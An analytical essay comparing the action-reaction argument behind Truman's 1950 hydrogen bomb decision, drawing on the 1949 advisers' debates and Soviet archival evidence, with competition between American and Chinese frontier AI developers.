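# Action and Reaction in the Nuclear Arms Race as an Analogy for Competition in Frontier AI

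## The argument and the two races it compares

The action-reaction argument in the study of arms races is the claim that one side's arming causes the other to arm more than it otherwise would. The simplest version has a leader, which reaches some capability first, and a follower, which reaches it later. By pushing ahead, the leader may spur the follower to work harder or give it part of what it needs. If the follower then catches up soon afterwards, the leader has gained little or no safety, and both sides live with a more dangerous technology than before. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies this reasoning to military AI: competition pushes all parties to advance their weaponry, no one gains much of an advantage, and the risk to everyone grows.

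The comparison is based on the history of the American hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists advised against a crash programme to build it, partly because they doubted that going first would make the United States safer. President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later. Political scientists call this kind of situation a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

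Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar case about the United States and China. They argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could end with a rival overtaking the United States, with a war, or with humans losing control of the AI. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define "AGI Racing" as the view that major actors, especially powerful nations, serve their own interest by speeding up their most advanced AI work to build highly capable AI before competitors can. They reject this view, partly because they doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely.

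Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, but specialists make them with some care. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works describe both technologies as capable of great good and great harm, and as the object of intense competition between great powers. Most scholars still avoid the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Critics of the analogy also point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work on it.

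### Fission, fusion and Truman's decision

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei such as those of uranium-235 or plutonium. Each split releases energy and neutrons, which split more nuclei, so a chain reaction runs through the material in a tiny fraction of a second. Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones. The usual fuels are deuterium and tritium, both heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse only under extreme heat, such as that produced by stars or a fission bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), the centre of an exploding fission bomb exceeds 100 million degrees, and the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested in 1942 that such an explosion could ignite deuterium.

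A hydrogen bomb puts that suggestion into practice by using a fission bomb to set off a mass of fusion fuel. American scientists in the 1940s called it "the Super". It was important because it could be made so large: deuterium is cheap, and a designer can keep adding more. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that once the ignition problem was solved, only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power. The committee passed on a general estimate of some hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs. The first American test of a thermonuclear device, in November 1952, released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT, compared with some 13,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb.

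The United States decided to build the hydrogen bomb in response to an unexpectedly early Soviet atomic test. Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Many of the physicists who had made them expected the monopoly to last at least another five years, and Truman had expected it to last decades. On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft flying east of the Kamchatka peninsula collected a radioactive air sample. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009), a panel of scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion in late August, and Truman told the public on 23 September.

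Truman then had to choose between an intensive effort to build the Super and some form of restraint. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pursued the idea longest, wanted to build it. So did the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, who proposed "an intensive effort to get ahead". The General Advisory Committee and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, were opposed. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice and asked them, "Can the Russians do it?" All agreed that they could, and Truman replied, "We have no choice, we'll go ahead."

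The officials were right that the Soviet Union could build the weapon. It announced a thermonuclear explosion in August 1953 and carried out its first major hydrogen bomb test in November 1955. The American lead after the 1952 test was therefore nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts. But Soviet ability settles less than Truman's reply suggests. If the Americans had held back, the Russians might have built the weapon later or with less urgency. The dates alone cannot show what would have happened.

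### Frontier AI in late 2026

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. Training produces the model's parameters, or weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it behaves. Most leading American developers keep their best models closed, which means they hold the weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Published estimates of the lag in late 2026 range from three to nine months.

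The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In China they include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the smaller firms DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, and the electronics maker Xiaomi. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a careers organisation concerned with risks from AI, describes the Chinese companies as inventive but poor. It reports that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Most of the Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, but the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 4 is closed, and among the American companies Google has released open-weight models called Gemma.

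By late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65 points on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country, scored 47. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it had scored 55 on its release a month earlier, level with or above every American flagship except Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The gap widened partly because Anthropic released a stronger model in between and partly because Artificial Analysis changed its method.

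"Leader" and "follower" are therefore looser terms in AI than they were in 1949, when each meant one government. Anthropic leads OpenAI on some tests and trails it on others, while American companies as a group lead Chinese ones. It usually matters which pair a writer means, because a company that fears losing customers may respond to the same event differently from a government that fears a foreign army.

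### The four premises

The conclusion that a leader should not push ahead rests on four premises:

1. The rival reacts to the leader's advance.
2. The rival would not have got there as soon anyway.
3. The leader's work itself helps the rival.
4. The rival would match the leader's restraint, or at least would not exploit it.

A leader's advance could speed up a rival by provoking a reaction (premise 1) or by helping it (premise 3), and the argument needs only one of these. It also needs premise 2, because a rival could react strongly, copy a great deal, and still finish when it would have anyway.

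Premise 1 contains two claims that people often confuse. One is that the rival tries harder, by spending more money, moving staff, or giving a programme higher priority. The other is that it succeeds sooner. The American response to the Soviet atomic test shows that effort can rise without it being clear that success came sooner. (Here the leader was reacting to the follower, the reverse of the direction that the argument usually assumes.) Truman gave hydrogen bomb research the highest priority in March 1950, so American effort rose. But the design that worked came from an idea that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had about a year later, and it is hard to say whether extra effort brought that idea forward. Teller believed that moral support from men like Oppenheimer after Hiroshima would have saved four years. Some other scientists thought that Teller's own fixation on a very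 large bomb had slowed the work.

The same gap between effort and result affects evidence about AI. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tests whether developers produce stronger models when their rivals are stronger. It predicts a new model's strength in a given skill from the strength of the model it replaces and of the rival frontier in that skill. The coefficient on the rival frontier is −0.078 with a standard error of 0.116. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the test finds no sign that stronger rivals lead to stronger new models, though a modest positive effect of up to about 0.15 would also fit the data. The result is weak evidence about effort, because a company that worked hard to answer a competitor but ended up with the model it would have built anyway would look the same in this regression as a company that ignored the competitor.

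Premise 2 can fail even when no developer reacts to or copies another. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how, as developers use computing more efficiently, a given budget buys a more capable model. The largest investor reaches a new capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, once the cost has fallen far enough, and by then the largest investor has a more capable model. If this were the only process at work, when the follower reached a capability would depend on the trend in costs, and a leader's restraint would delay the follower only to the extent that the leader's own work drives costs down.

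Premise 3 is about what passes from one side to the other. In the nuclear case, the obvious channel was espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union data on the atomic bomb. AI has other channels, such as distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire some of its abilities. A leader may also help followers by showing that something can be done, so they know where to spend their money (a demonstration effect).

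The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates a follower's own progress from what it gets from the leader in a single equation. In simplified form:

follower's rate of progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The first term is the progress the follower would make by itself. The second is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and so contributes less as the gap narrows. In Gan's worked example, the follower starts six months behind and draws about 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag, because there is less and less left to copy. Gan took the six and 12 months from a published scenario, and the 81 per cent follows from them, so none of these figures is a measurement. The equation also leaves out premise 1, since its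 follower runs at full speed whatever the leader does.

The policy choice depends on premise 4, because even if pushing ahead makes things worse, stopping alone could be worse still. Matching means that the rival slows down too. Not exploiting is a weaker condition, in which the rival carries on but doesn't gain enough to endanger the side that held back. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian quotes the standard worry from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". This implies that a large enough lead would make some slowing safe, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large it would need to be, none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

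All four premises refer to "the rival", which suited 1949. Soviet scientists who learned how a hydrogen bomb worked still needed fissile material, tritium or some substitute for it, and a place to test. In AI, anyone who downloads a model may end up with the capability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presented the company's new model as open-weight in October 2026, and the files went up on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, in early November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, with extra conditions for large businesses. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training to limit misuse, but the released version still solves 81 per cent of the problems on one hard security test, against 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version.

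"Anyone" needs some qualification, because practically no single consumer machine could run the model. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, and about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression. A company, a university or a criminal group with money for rented servers could run it. Such a user has not reacted to anything and has done no research, so premise 1 does not apply to them, except through the developer that chose to publish. A promise of restraint between two governments would not bind them either, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies they already have.

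## What the advisers of 1949 argued

In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build the Super. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on the last weekend of the month, heard from physicists, diplomats and military leaders, and had written their report by Sunday 30 October. None of the eight endorsed a high-priority programme.

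Their main objection was moral. The General Advisory Committee thought that nobody could confine the effects of such a large bomb to military targets. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, signed a majority annex stating that the weapon should never exist, since it might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the American commitment not to build it to depend on how the Soviet government responded to a proposed pledge.

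This opposition was new. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that the committee had gone along with slow research on the Super since early 1947. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and he later said Conant's influence had changed his mind. Galison and Bernstein consider it a serious weakness that the members never explained why a programme they had accepted for more than two years became wrong once others wanted to speed it up. Oppenheimer struggled with the same point at the 1954 hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he first told the government's lawyer that the committee's opposition had not been permanent, then agreed that he had signed an annex opposing the weapon outright.

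The committee argued against only one nuclear weapon. In the same report it asked the Commission to study expanding the production of fissionable material and to work harder on atomic weapons for battlefield use. It also backed the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to increase its power. So its members did not assume that every American advance would provoke the Soviet Union.

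### What they thought was technically possible

The committee expected that the fission bomb would need tritium as an intermediate fuel to ignite the deuterium. Nobody knew whether this would work. The committee thought only a full test could settle the matter, and warned that it might take many. Even so, the members gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

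On 9 November the Commission's chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman its own advice in *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, which listed points on which all five commissioners agreed. They too put the odds of success at better than even, with at least three years of development, and expected that the only definitive test would be to make a bomb. They thought the general principles were so widely known that discussing them publicly would reveal no secrets. They also said the Russians were "familiar with the ideas" and could probably build a bomb in about the time the United States would need.

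That estimate is hard to reconcile with the majority annex, whose six signatories thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have the weapon within a decade. If American scientists could probably build it in five years and Soviet scientists were about as fast, the Soviet Union would need more than ten only if the weapon proved impossible or Soviet leaders did not try very hard. The six said that the weapon might prove impossible, but not how hard they expected the Soviet Union to try. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and wanted the Super built, criticized their view of Soviet progress in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*. He pointed out that some of the same people had argued since 1945 that Russia would soon make an atomic bomb by its own efforts. They had been right, and he thought the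 same reasoning applied to the Super.

### What they claimed about Soviet behaviour

Five statements in the two documents bear on how the Soviet Union would behave, and they do not all point the same way.

Some people wanted to build the Super because the Russians might. The majority replied that American development "will not prove a deterrent to them". This reply could be true even if American work had no effect on Soviet work at all.

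All eight members were "reluctant to see the United States take the initiative in precipitating this development". The word "precipitating" is the closest thing in the report to the action-reaction claim, because it suggests that the United States would set off something that might otherwise happen later or not at all. But the sentence does not mention the Soviet Union, and "this development" could simply mean the arrival of the weapon. McMahon objected that the phrase only made sense if Russian scientists had never thought of the Super.

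The majority also held that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon", at least until world opinion changed. This amounts to a worry about a demonstration effect, and the worry is stronger given the technical premise that only a full test could settle whether the weapon would work. The majority did not say what other countries would learn from a test, and went on to discuss the moral effect of restraint.

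The six advisers wrote that American restraint offered a "unique opportunity of providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". They were describing how it might affect other countries, but they did not predict that the Soviet Union would follow the example.

All five members of the Commission told Truman that for both countries to proceed with Super programmes "would intensify in a new way the arms race". This would be true even if neither programme influenced the other, since the race becomes more dangerous when both countries are building larger bombs. Two of the five also favoured building the weapon if diplomacy failed, so they evidently did not regard the point as decisive.

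Neither the committee nor the Commission wrote that American work would make the Soviet Union work harder or finish sooner.

### Where the stronger claim appears

Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist who was campaigning for the Super, waited outside the committee's meeting on Saturday 29 October and then had lunch with Oppenheimer and the physicist Robert Serber. Galison and Bernstein relate from Alvarez's testimony that Oppenheimer told him the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did, and would not if it did not. This is the full action-reaction argument, in both directions, and it is much bolder than anything Oppenheimer signed that weekend.

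The evidence for it is what one witness against Oppenheimer remembered at the 1954 hearing, more than four years later. Oppenheimer's own memory was no more reliable. He told the hearing that Seaborg, the absent ninth member, had given no opinion before the meeting, but according to Time, the lawyer then produced a letter in which Seaborg had given one. Seaborg wrote that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should refrain.

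A written version followed in December 1949, when the committee met again and repeated its advice. John Manley, its secretary, attached a memorandum that the majority endorsed. In Galison and Bernstein's summary, he argued that American development would inevitably assist Soviet efforts towards the weapon, which is different from arguing that it would make Soviet leaders try harder. His claim is slightly at odds with the commissioners' view that the principles were already common knowledge, since any help would then have to come from the details of a design or from proof that one worked.

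Oppenheimer gave his own account in a closed session in 1954, recorded in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954). He believed that the Soviet atomic effort had been "quite imitative", so it had seemed natural to expect that Soviet work on the Super would be too, and "that we should not set the pace". The Soviets had had a successful American atomic bomb to imitate, but in 1949 there was no working Super, and on this reasoning the United States would do best not to give them one to copy.

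He explained what he and, he believed, his friends had thought, without insisting that he had been right. Although his recorded words come closest to stating the argument, he had come to doubt its most important step. He now considered that it "probably lay wholly beyond our power" to stop the Russians from somehow getting ahead with the weapon, and he said he knew too little about current intelligence to judge whether American actions had affected Soviet ones.

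Herbert York, a physicist who later ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, reconstructed the dispute in the 1970s in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He described the opponents as arguing that the United States had to decide to forgo the weapon before it could persuade others to do the same. This claim is weaker than the one Alvarez remembered, because it leaves open whether persuasion would succeed if the United States held back. York's version fits the documents of 1949 better than Alvarez's does.

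### Why the risk of cheating seemed bearable

The advisers did not need the stronger claim because of how they compared the possible outcomes. In 1954 Oppenheimer explained that they had wanted to avoid a thermonuclear race even if the United States could start a couple of years ahead or build more bombs. He said the United States was far more vulnerable to these weapons and far less likely to use them first. A world in which neither side had the Super was therefore much better for Americans than one in which both did.

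Suppose that the Soviet Union was certain to build the Super if the United States did. Holding back was then the better bet if:

(chance that the Soviet Union also holds back) × (gain from neither side having the Super) > (chance that it builds anyway) × (loss from being the side without one)

The advisers never wrote this down, but it shows what had to be true for their argument to hold. They thought the loss on the right was small, and if so, even a small chance of Soviet restraint justified holding back. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and one of the six, wrote to Lilienthal in December that an offer to renounce the bomb might give the world some hope, and added, "Even a slim hope would be worth some cost."

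They thought the loss small mainly because the United States already had atomic bombs. The majority wrote that if the Soviet Union used the Super, reprisals from the large American stock of atomic bombs "would be comparably effective". Galison and Bernstein set out DuBridge's calculation. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a weapon with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. No realistic target was that large, and DuBridge estimated that thirty atomic bombs could do the same job. Each Super would also use fissionable material and reactor time that could have made eight atomic bombs. Allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super was only two or three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed.

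Figures from McMahon, who favoured the Super, support part of this argument. He put the area of Moscow at about 120 square miles and Leningrad at about 110, and calculated that 23 atomic bombs would match a Super that destroyed 150 square miles. At that rate, about 35 atomic bombs would have covered both cities. The commissioners agreed that, compared with continuing to make atomic bombs, a Super programme might not greatly increase the total area the United States could destroy by 1956.

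The other safeguard was detection. Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that the United States could detect a Soviet test, even without inspectors, and the commissioners believed they could detect the first one. If the Soviet Union needed a test to be sure its weapon worked, it could not develop a usable bomb in secret.

Among other objections, McMahon accused the advisers of inconsistency for calling the Super a wholly new kind of weapon and then saying that ordinary atomic bombs were an adequate reply to it. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because a weapon can add little against a country with only two or three cities large enough to need it and still be able to kill an enormous number of people.

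His point about retaliation is harder to answer. An attacker who used half a dozen Supers on large industrial areas would free hundreds of atomic bombs to strike air and sea bases, greatly reducing the victim's ability to hit back. The committee had compared the damage that bombs do once they arrive, but its report did not cover how many American bombers would survive to deliver them. Building American Supers would have helped somewhat, since one surviving bomber with a Super could do the work of many carrying atomic bombs, but it would not have solved the problem, because the Supers would have sat on the same bases.

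McMahon was also less confident about detection. He accepted that the blast would reveal a full-sized Super, but his informants had told him that distant instruments would not pick up the traces of tritium and deuterium. He also saw little use in learning that Russia was close to having the weapon if the United States was too far behind to catch up. Estimates at the time were that catching up would take three to five years, during which the advisers were relying on atomic bombs alone to keep the country safe.

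Galison and Bernstein point out a further difficulty in the minority annex. Fermi and Rabi wanted renunciation to depend on Soviet restraint, which implies that the United States would need the Super if the Soviet Union built one. Yet they also wrote that atomic bombs were adequate for military retaliation against a Super. If so, it is unclear why the Soviet response should have mattered. Neither the minority nor the majority explained whether the need would be military, diplomatic or psychological.

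### The case for building

The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised Truman against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss proposed secretly approaching the Soviet government about controlling weapons of mass destruction, then developing the Super if that failed and the military agreed. The commissioners therefore disagreed more about what to do first than about whether ever to build the weapon. Smyth wanted an early review if new negotiations failed. He preferred to begin with a negative decision because it would be a gesture of good faith and easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

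Lilienthal's own reasons had little to do with Soviet reactions. He thought that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems, and that the Super would reinforce this mistake and persuade much of the world that the United States had given up on peace.

Dean mainly feared a Soviet monopoly, and his statement to Truman warned that announcing the United States would not build the Super would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly in this field". He expected the announcement to shake Western Europe's confidence and to have no good effect on the Kremlin. He also thought it unwise to give up the weapon before anyone had properly studied its value, since knowing that a single American bomb could obliterate Moscow might lead Soviet leaders to postpone a war.

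Strauss asked Smyth in writing whether the Super was within Soviet capabilities and whether the Soviets might reasonably undertake it. Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss also asked whether the United States could then risk not having it. Smyth wrote, "I don't know," and asked in return whether the country could risk the international situation it had helped to create.

In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November, Strauss (1949) estimated that developing the weapon would take about two years, so a Soviet project that had started some years earlier might be nearly finished. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to give up the weapon on moral grounds. He warned that American renunciation of the weapon "could very easily result in its unilateral possession by the Soviet Government", and he doubted that the Kremlin would believe an announcement of restraint. He also worried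 that a decision to build the weapon after a public promise not to might look like a sign of hostile intent.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had reached a similar position two days earlier. They wrote that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable", and that an American decision not to develop it "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Their only evidence for the second claim was information that the weapon might be within Soviet capability, which does not show that the Soviet Union would build it regardless of what Americans did.

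In 1945 Edward Teller wrote to Fermi, in a letter that Galison and Bernstein quote, that if the weapon was possible nobody could prevent it, and that "All that we can do is to retard its completion by some years." He thought those years would be better spent learning how bad the weapon could be. By October 1949 he was warning colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

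The supporters and the advisers were mostly weighing different outcomes. Strauss, Dean and the Joint Chiefs compared a world in which both countries had the Super with one in which only the Soviet Union did, and they found the second unacceptable. The advisers compared a world in which both countries had it with one in which neither did. Which comparison was more relevant depended on how likely the Soviet Union was to hold back, but neither group gave an estimate of this. They had evidence about what Soviet scientists could do, but very little about what Soviet leaders had decided.

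### Truman's decision

Truman had asked a special committee of the National Security Council for advice. Its members were Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Lilienthal opposed the Super and Johnson favoured it, so Acheson's view mattered most. Acheson talked privately with Oppenheimer but was not convinced. According to an associate, he asked how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

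The opposition weakened in January. Smyth hinted to Congress's Joint Committee that he might now support the Super, and Pike said he no longer knew what his views were. The Joint Chiefs sent a longer argument for the weapon, which Truman thought "made a lot of sense". At the end of the month the three officials unanimously recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. Acheson had wanted to add that the president should postpone any decision on producing the weapon in quantity, but dropped the clause when Johnson objected. The three presented their recommendation to Truman in a seven-minute meeting.

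Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that he had told the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue" to make clear that the work was not new. Truman also ordered officials to release nothing further about the weapon without his approval. The day after the announcement, he learned of Klaus Fuchs's espionage. Fuchs had attended a Los Alamos conference on the Super in 1946. Oppenheimer doubted that anything Fuchs learned there could help the Russians much, but the news of his spying added to the pressure for speed. On 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations to produce the hydrogen bomb, before American scientists knew how to make one work.

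## Whether American restraint would have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb

Premise 2 is that the rival would not have got there as soon anyway, which here means that the Soviet Union would have taken longer to build a hydrogen bomb if Truman had decided against developing the weapon. For decades Western writers had to judge this from Soviet tests and a few public statements. Using documents that came out of Russia after the Cold War, historians can now date the main Soviet decisions and, in some cases, see what prompted them. The documents cannot settle what Stalin would have done if Truman had decided otherwise, so the answer is still partly a matter of judgement.

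### The two programmes

American physicists started work on the hydrogen bomb first. Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, reports that Los Alamos had a fairly complete design by the end of 1945. In this design, called the "classical Super", a fission bomb would ignite one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, and the reaction would spread along it.

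German Goncharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1955, dates Soviet interest to 1945, when intelligence reports about the American work began to reach Moscow. That December the physicist Yakov Zeldovich presented a report on igniting a cylinder of deuterium. Officials ordered some measurements but no programme, and a small group of theorists began work the next summer. In 1948, after Klaus Fuchs passed on a description of the American design, the government brought in a second group under the physicist Igor Tamm to check whether such a bomb was feasible. Tamm's student Andrei Sakharov soon thought of a different design.

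| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–46 | Los Alamos completes the classical Super concept | First report on the idea; a small theoretical group starts |
| 1948 | Theoretical work continues at low priority | A second group starts under Tamm |
| Mid-1949 | | Scientists recommend a programme; leaders do not act |
| Early 1950 | Truman announces his decision on 31 January | Government orders a hydrogen bomb on 26 February |
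| Spring 1951 | Teller and Ulam report their design; George and Item tests | |
| November 1952 | Mike test, 10 megatons; King test, 500 kilotons | |
| August 1953 | | "Layer cake" test, 400 kilotons |
| March 1954 | Bravo test, 15 megatons | Scientists find a two-stage design in March and April |
| November 1955 | | Two-stage test, 1.6 megatons |

These devices differed a great deal. George used a large fission explosion to start a small fusion reaction, which proved that this was possible. Item tested the booster, which Los Alamos had planned before the Soviet atomic test. Mike was the first device to use the two-stage design that Teller and Ulam had reported in 1951. In this design, a fission bomb goes off in one part of a heavy casing, and its radiation compresses a capsule of fusion fuel in another part until the fuel ignites. Designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like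 by enlarging the capsule. But Mike weighed some 80 tons, because its deuterium had to be kept liquid at very low temperatures, so it was not a usable weapon. King was an ordinary but very powerful fission bomb.

The Soviet bomb of August 1953, Sakharov's "layer cake", had only one stage. According to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017), it had alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, a solid fusion fuel, around a core of uranium-235, and conventional explosives compressed the whole assembly. About 80 per cent of the energy came from fission. The American physicist Hans Bethe, who helped to analyse the fallout, later called the bomb "a glorified booster".

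Wellerstein and Geist find this too dismissive, since Mike drew about the same share of its energy from fission as the Soviet device, which, unlike Mike, would fit in an aircraft. The Soviet device's real weakness was that conventional explosives cannot compress a much bigger ball well enough, so designers struggled to raise its power without large amounts of scarce material. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, dropping it from an aircraft after halving its power for safety. The three years between Mike and this test are a fairer measure of the American lead in bombs of almost unlimited size than the nine months between Mike and the earlier Soviet device.

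### What prompted the Soviet decisions

Judging by the dates in early 1950, the United States and the Soviet Union could easily have reached the same conclusion independently. York wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that both had started high-priority programmes at about the same time. The historian David Holloway pointed out in a 1979–80 *Research note* that Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus.

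Goncharov found in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet leaders put off any new decision about the hydrogen bomb until Truman announced his. Within four days of the announcement, the Special Committee, which supervised the Soviet atomic project, was discussing how to speed up the work. On 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered the development of both the layer cake and the Soviet version of the classical Super, as well as the production of tritium.

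Holloway, who later interviewed many of the Soviet participants, gives the same account in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In the summer of 1949, the scientists advised Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the atomic project, to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and he did nothing. After Truman's announcement, Beria immediately asked for draft decrees and sent them to Stalin, who signed them at once. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the weapon would be difficult and expensive but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans were going to have it.

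Beria had a good reason to wait at first, because he was preoccupied with testing the fission bomb that a Soviet Super would need. But that test took place on 29 August 1949, and Moscow took no action on the recommendation for another five months. It would probably have acted at some point, since its scientists were already working on the weapon and thought it possible. Truman's announcement brought the order forward, though it is impossible to say whether by weeks or years.

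If the Soviet government had ordered the hydrogen bomb six months later, the bomb might have been delayed by less than six months, provided the theorists had kept working in the meantime. The February decree called for a test of a layer-cake model in June 1952. By late 1951 this was clearly unrealistic, and the government moved the date to March 1953. The test took place in August 1953, 14 months later than first planned. The government badly wanted the bomb but still had to wait for calculations and materials.

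York thought that the American Mike test gave Soviet scientists "the powerful stimulus of knowing" that a much better design existed. Holloway now doubts this. Soviet officials did not know how powerful Mike had been and were not even certain that it was thermonuclear. News of the test did reach Beria in some form, and in December 1952 he told Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, to "marshal every effort" to finish the layer cake. But Soviet scientists were already committed to that design and were only eight months from testing it.

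The American Bravo test, in March 1954, had a much larger effect. In November 1953 the Soviet government had ordered a more powerful layer cake, but the theorists were losing hope that conventional explosives could compress it well enough. In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb in which hot gas from a fission explosion would compress the second stage. Goncharov recalls that the theorists lost enthusiasm because they seriously doubted this would work. After Bravo, he writes, it was clear that the Americans had an effective method, and that it could not be a version of either of the older designs. Within weeks the Soviet team realised that radiation could compress the second stage.

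York was therefore probably right that an American explosion helped Soviet scientists find the two-stage design, but it was Bravo, not the one he named. The correction doesn't hurt his argument much, because the United States would not have set off Bravo either if it had given up the Super. It is less certain how long the Soviet team would have needed without Bravo. Sakharov had suggested compressing the layer cake with a separate atomic explosion as early as 1949, and Viktor Davidenko had been urging his colleagues to work on two stages since 1952. By January 1954 they had most of what they needed. York guessed that the missing step would have taken them some years longer, but it might have taken much less time.

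### York's alternative history

York asked whether the Soviet Union would have been slower and how much danger the United States would have been in if Truman had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice. To answer the second question, he worked through two versions of events.

In both versions, the United States gives up the Super in early 1950 but continues work on the booster and better fission bombs, as the committee had recommended. The Soviet Union ignores this restraint and at first proceeds as it actually did, testing the layer cake in August 1953. By November 1952, the United States has tested King, its 500-kiloton fission bomb, so the layer cake lets the Soviet Union catch up in the size of a single explosion but not get ahead.

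York then assumes that the United States would have detected the layer cake, recognised that it was partly thermonuclear, and responded with a very large programme of its own. In reality Mike came 33 months after Truman's announcement. The same interval after August 1953 leads to the spring of 1956, and York gives April. He thought the Americans would probably have been somewhat quicker than this, for several reasons:

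- The programme would have had broader support than the one of 1950.
- Theoretical work on the Super would have continued in the meantime.
- The booster test of 1951 would have produced real data on fusion.
- Fast electronic computers, which were barely ready when scientists planned Mike, would have been in full use.

He therefore put the American equivalent of Mike somewhere between September 1955 and April 1956.

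York's two versions differ only in when the Soviet Union tests its first two-stage bomb. In the "worst plausible" version, it does so in November 1955, as it really did, within a few months of the United States. In the "most probable" version, Soviet scientists have no American example until the first American test shows them that a better design is possible. They do not test their own until 1957 or 1958, and the United States keeps a substantial lead.

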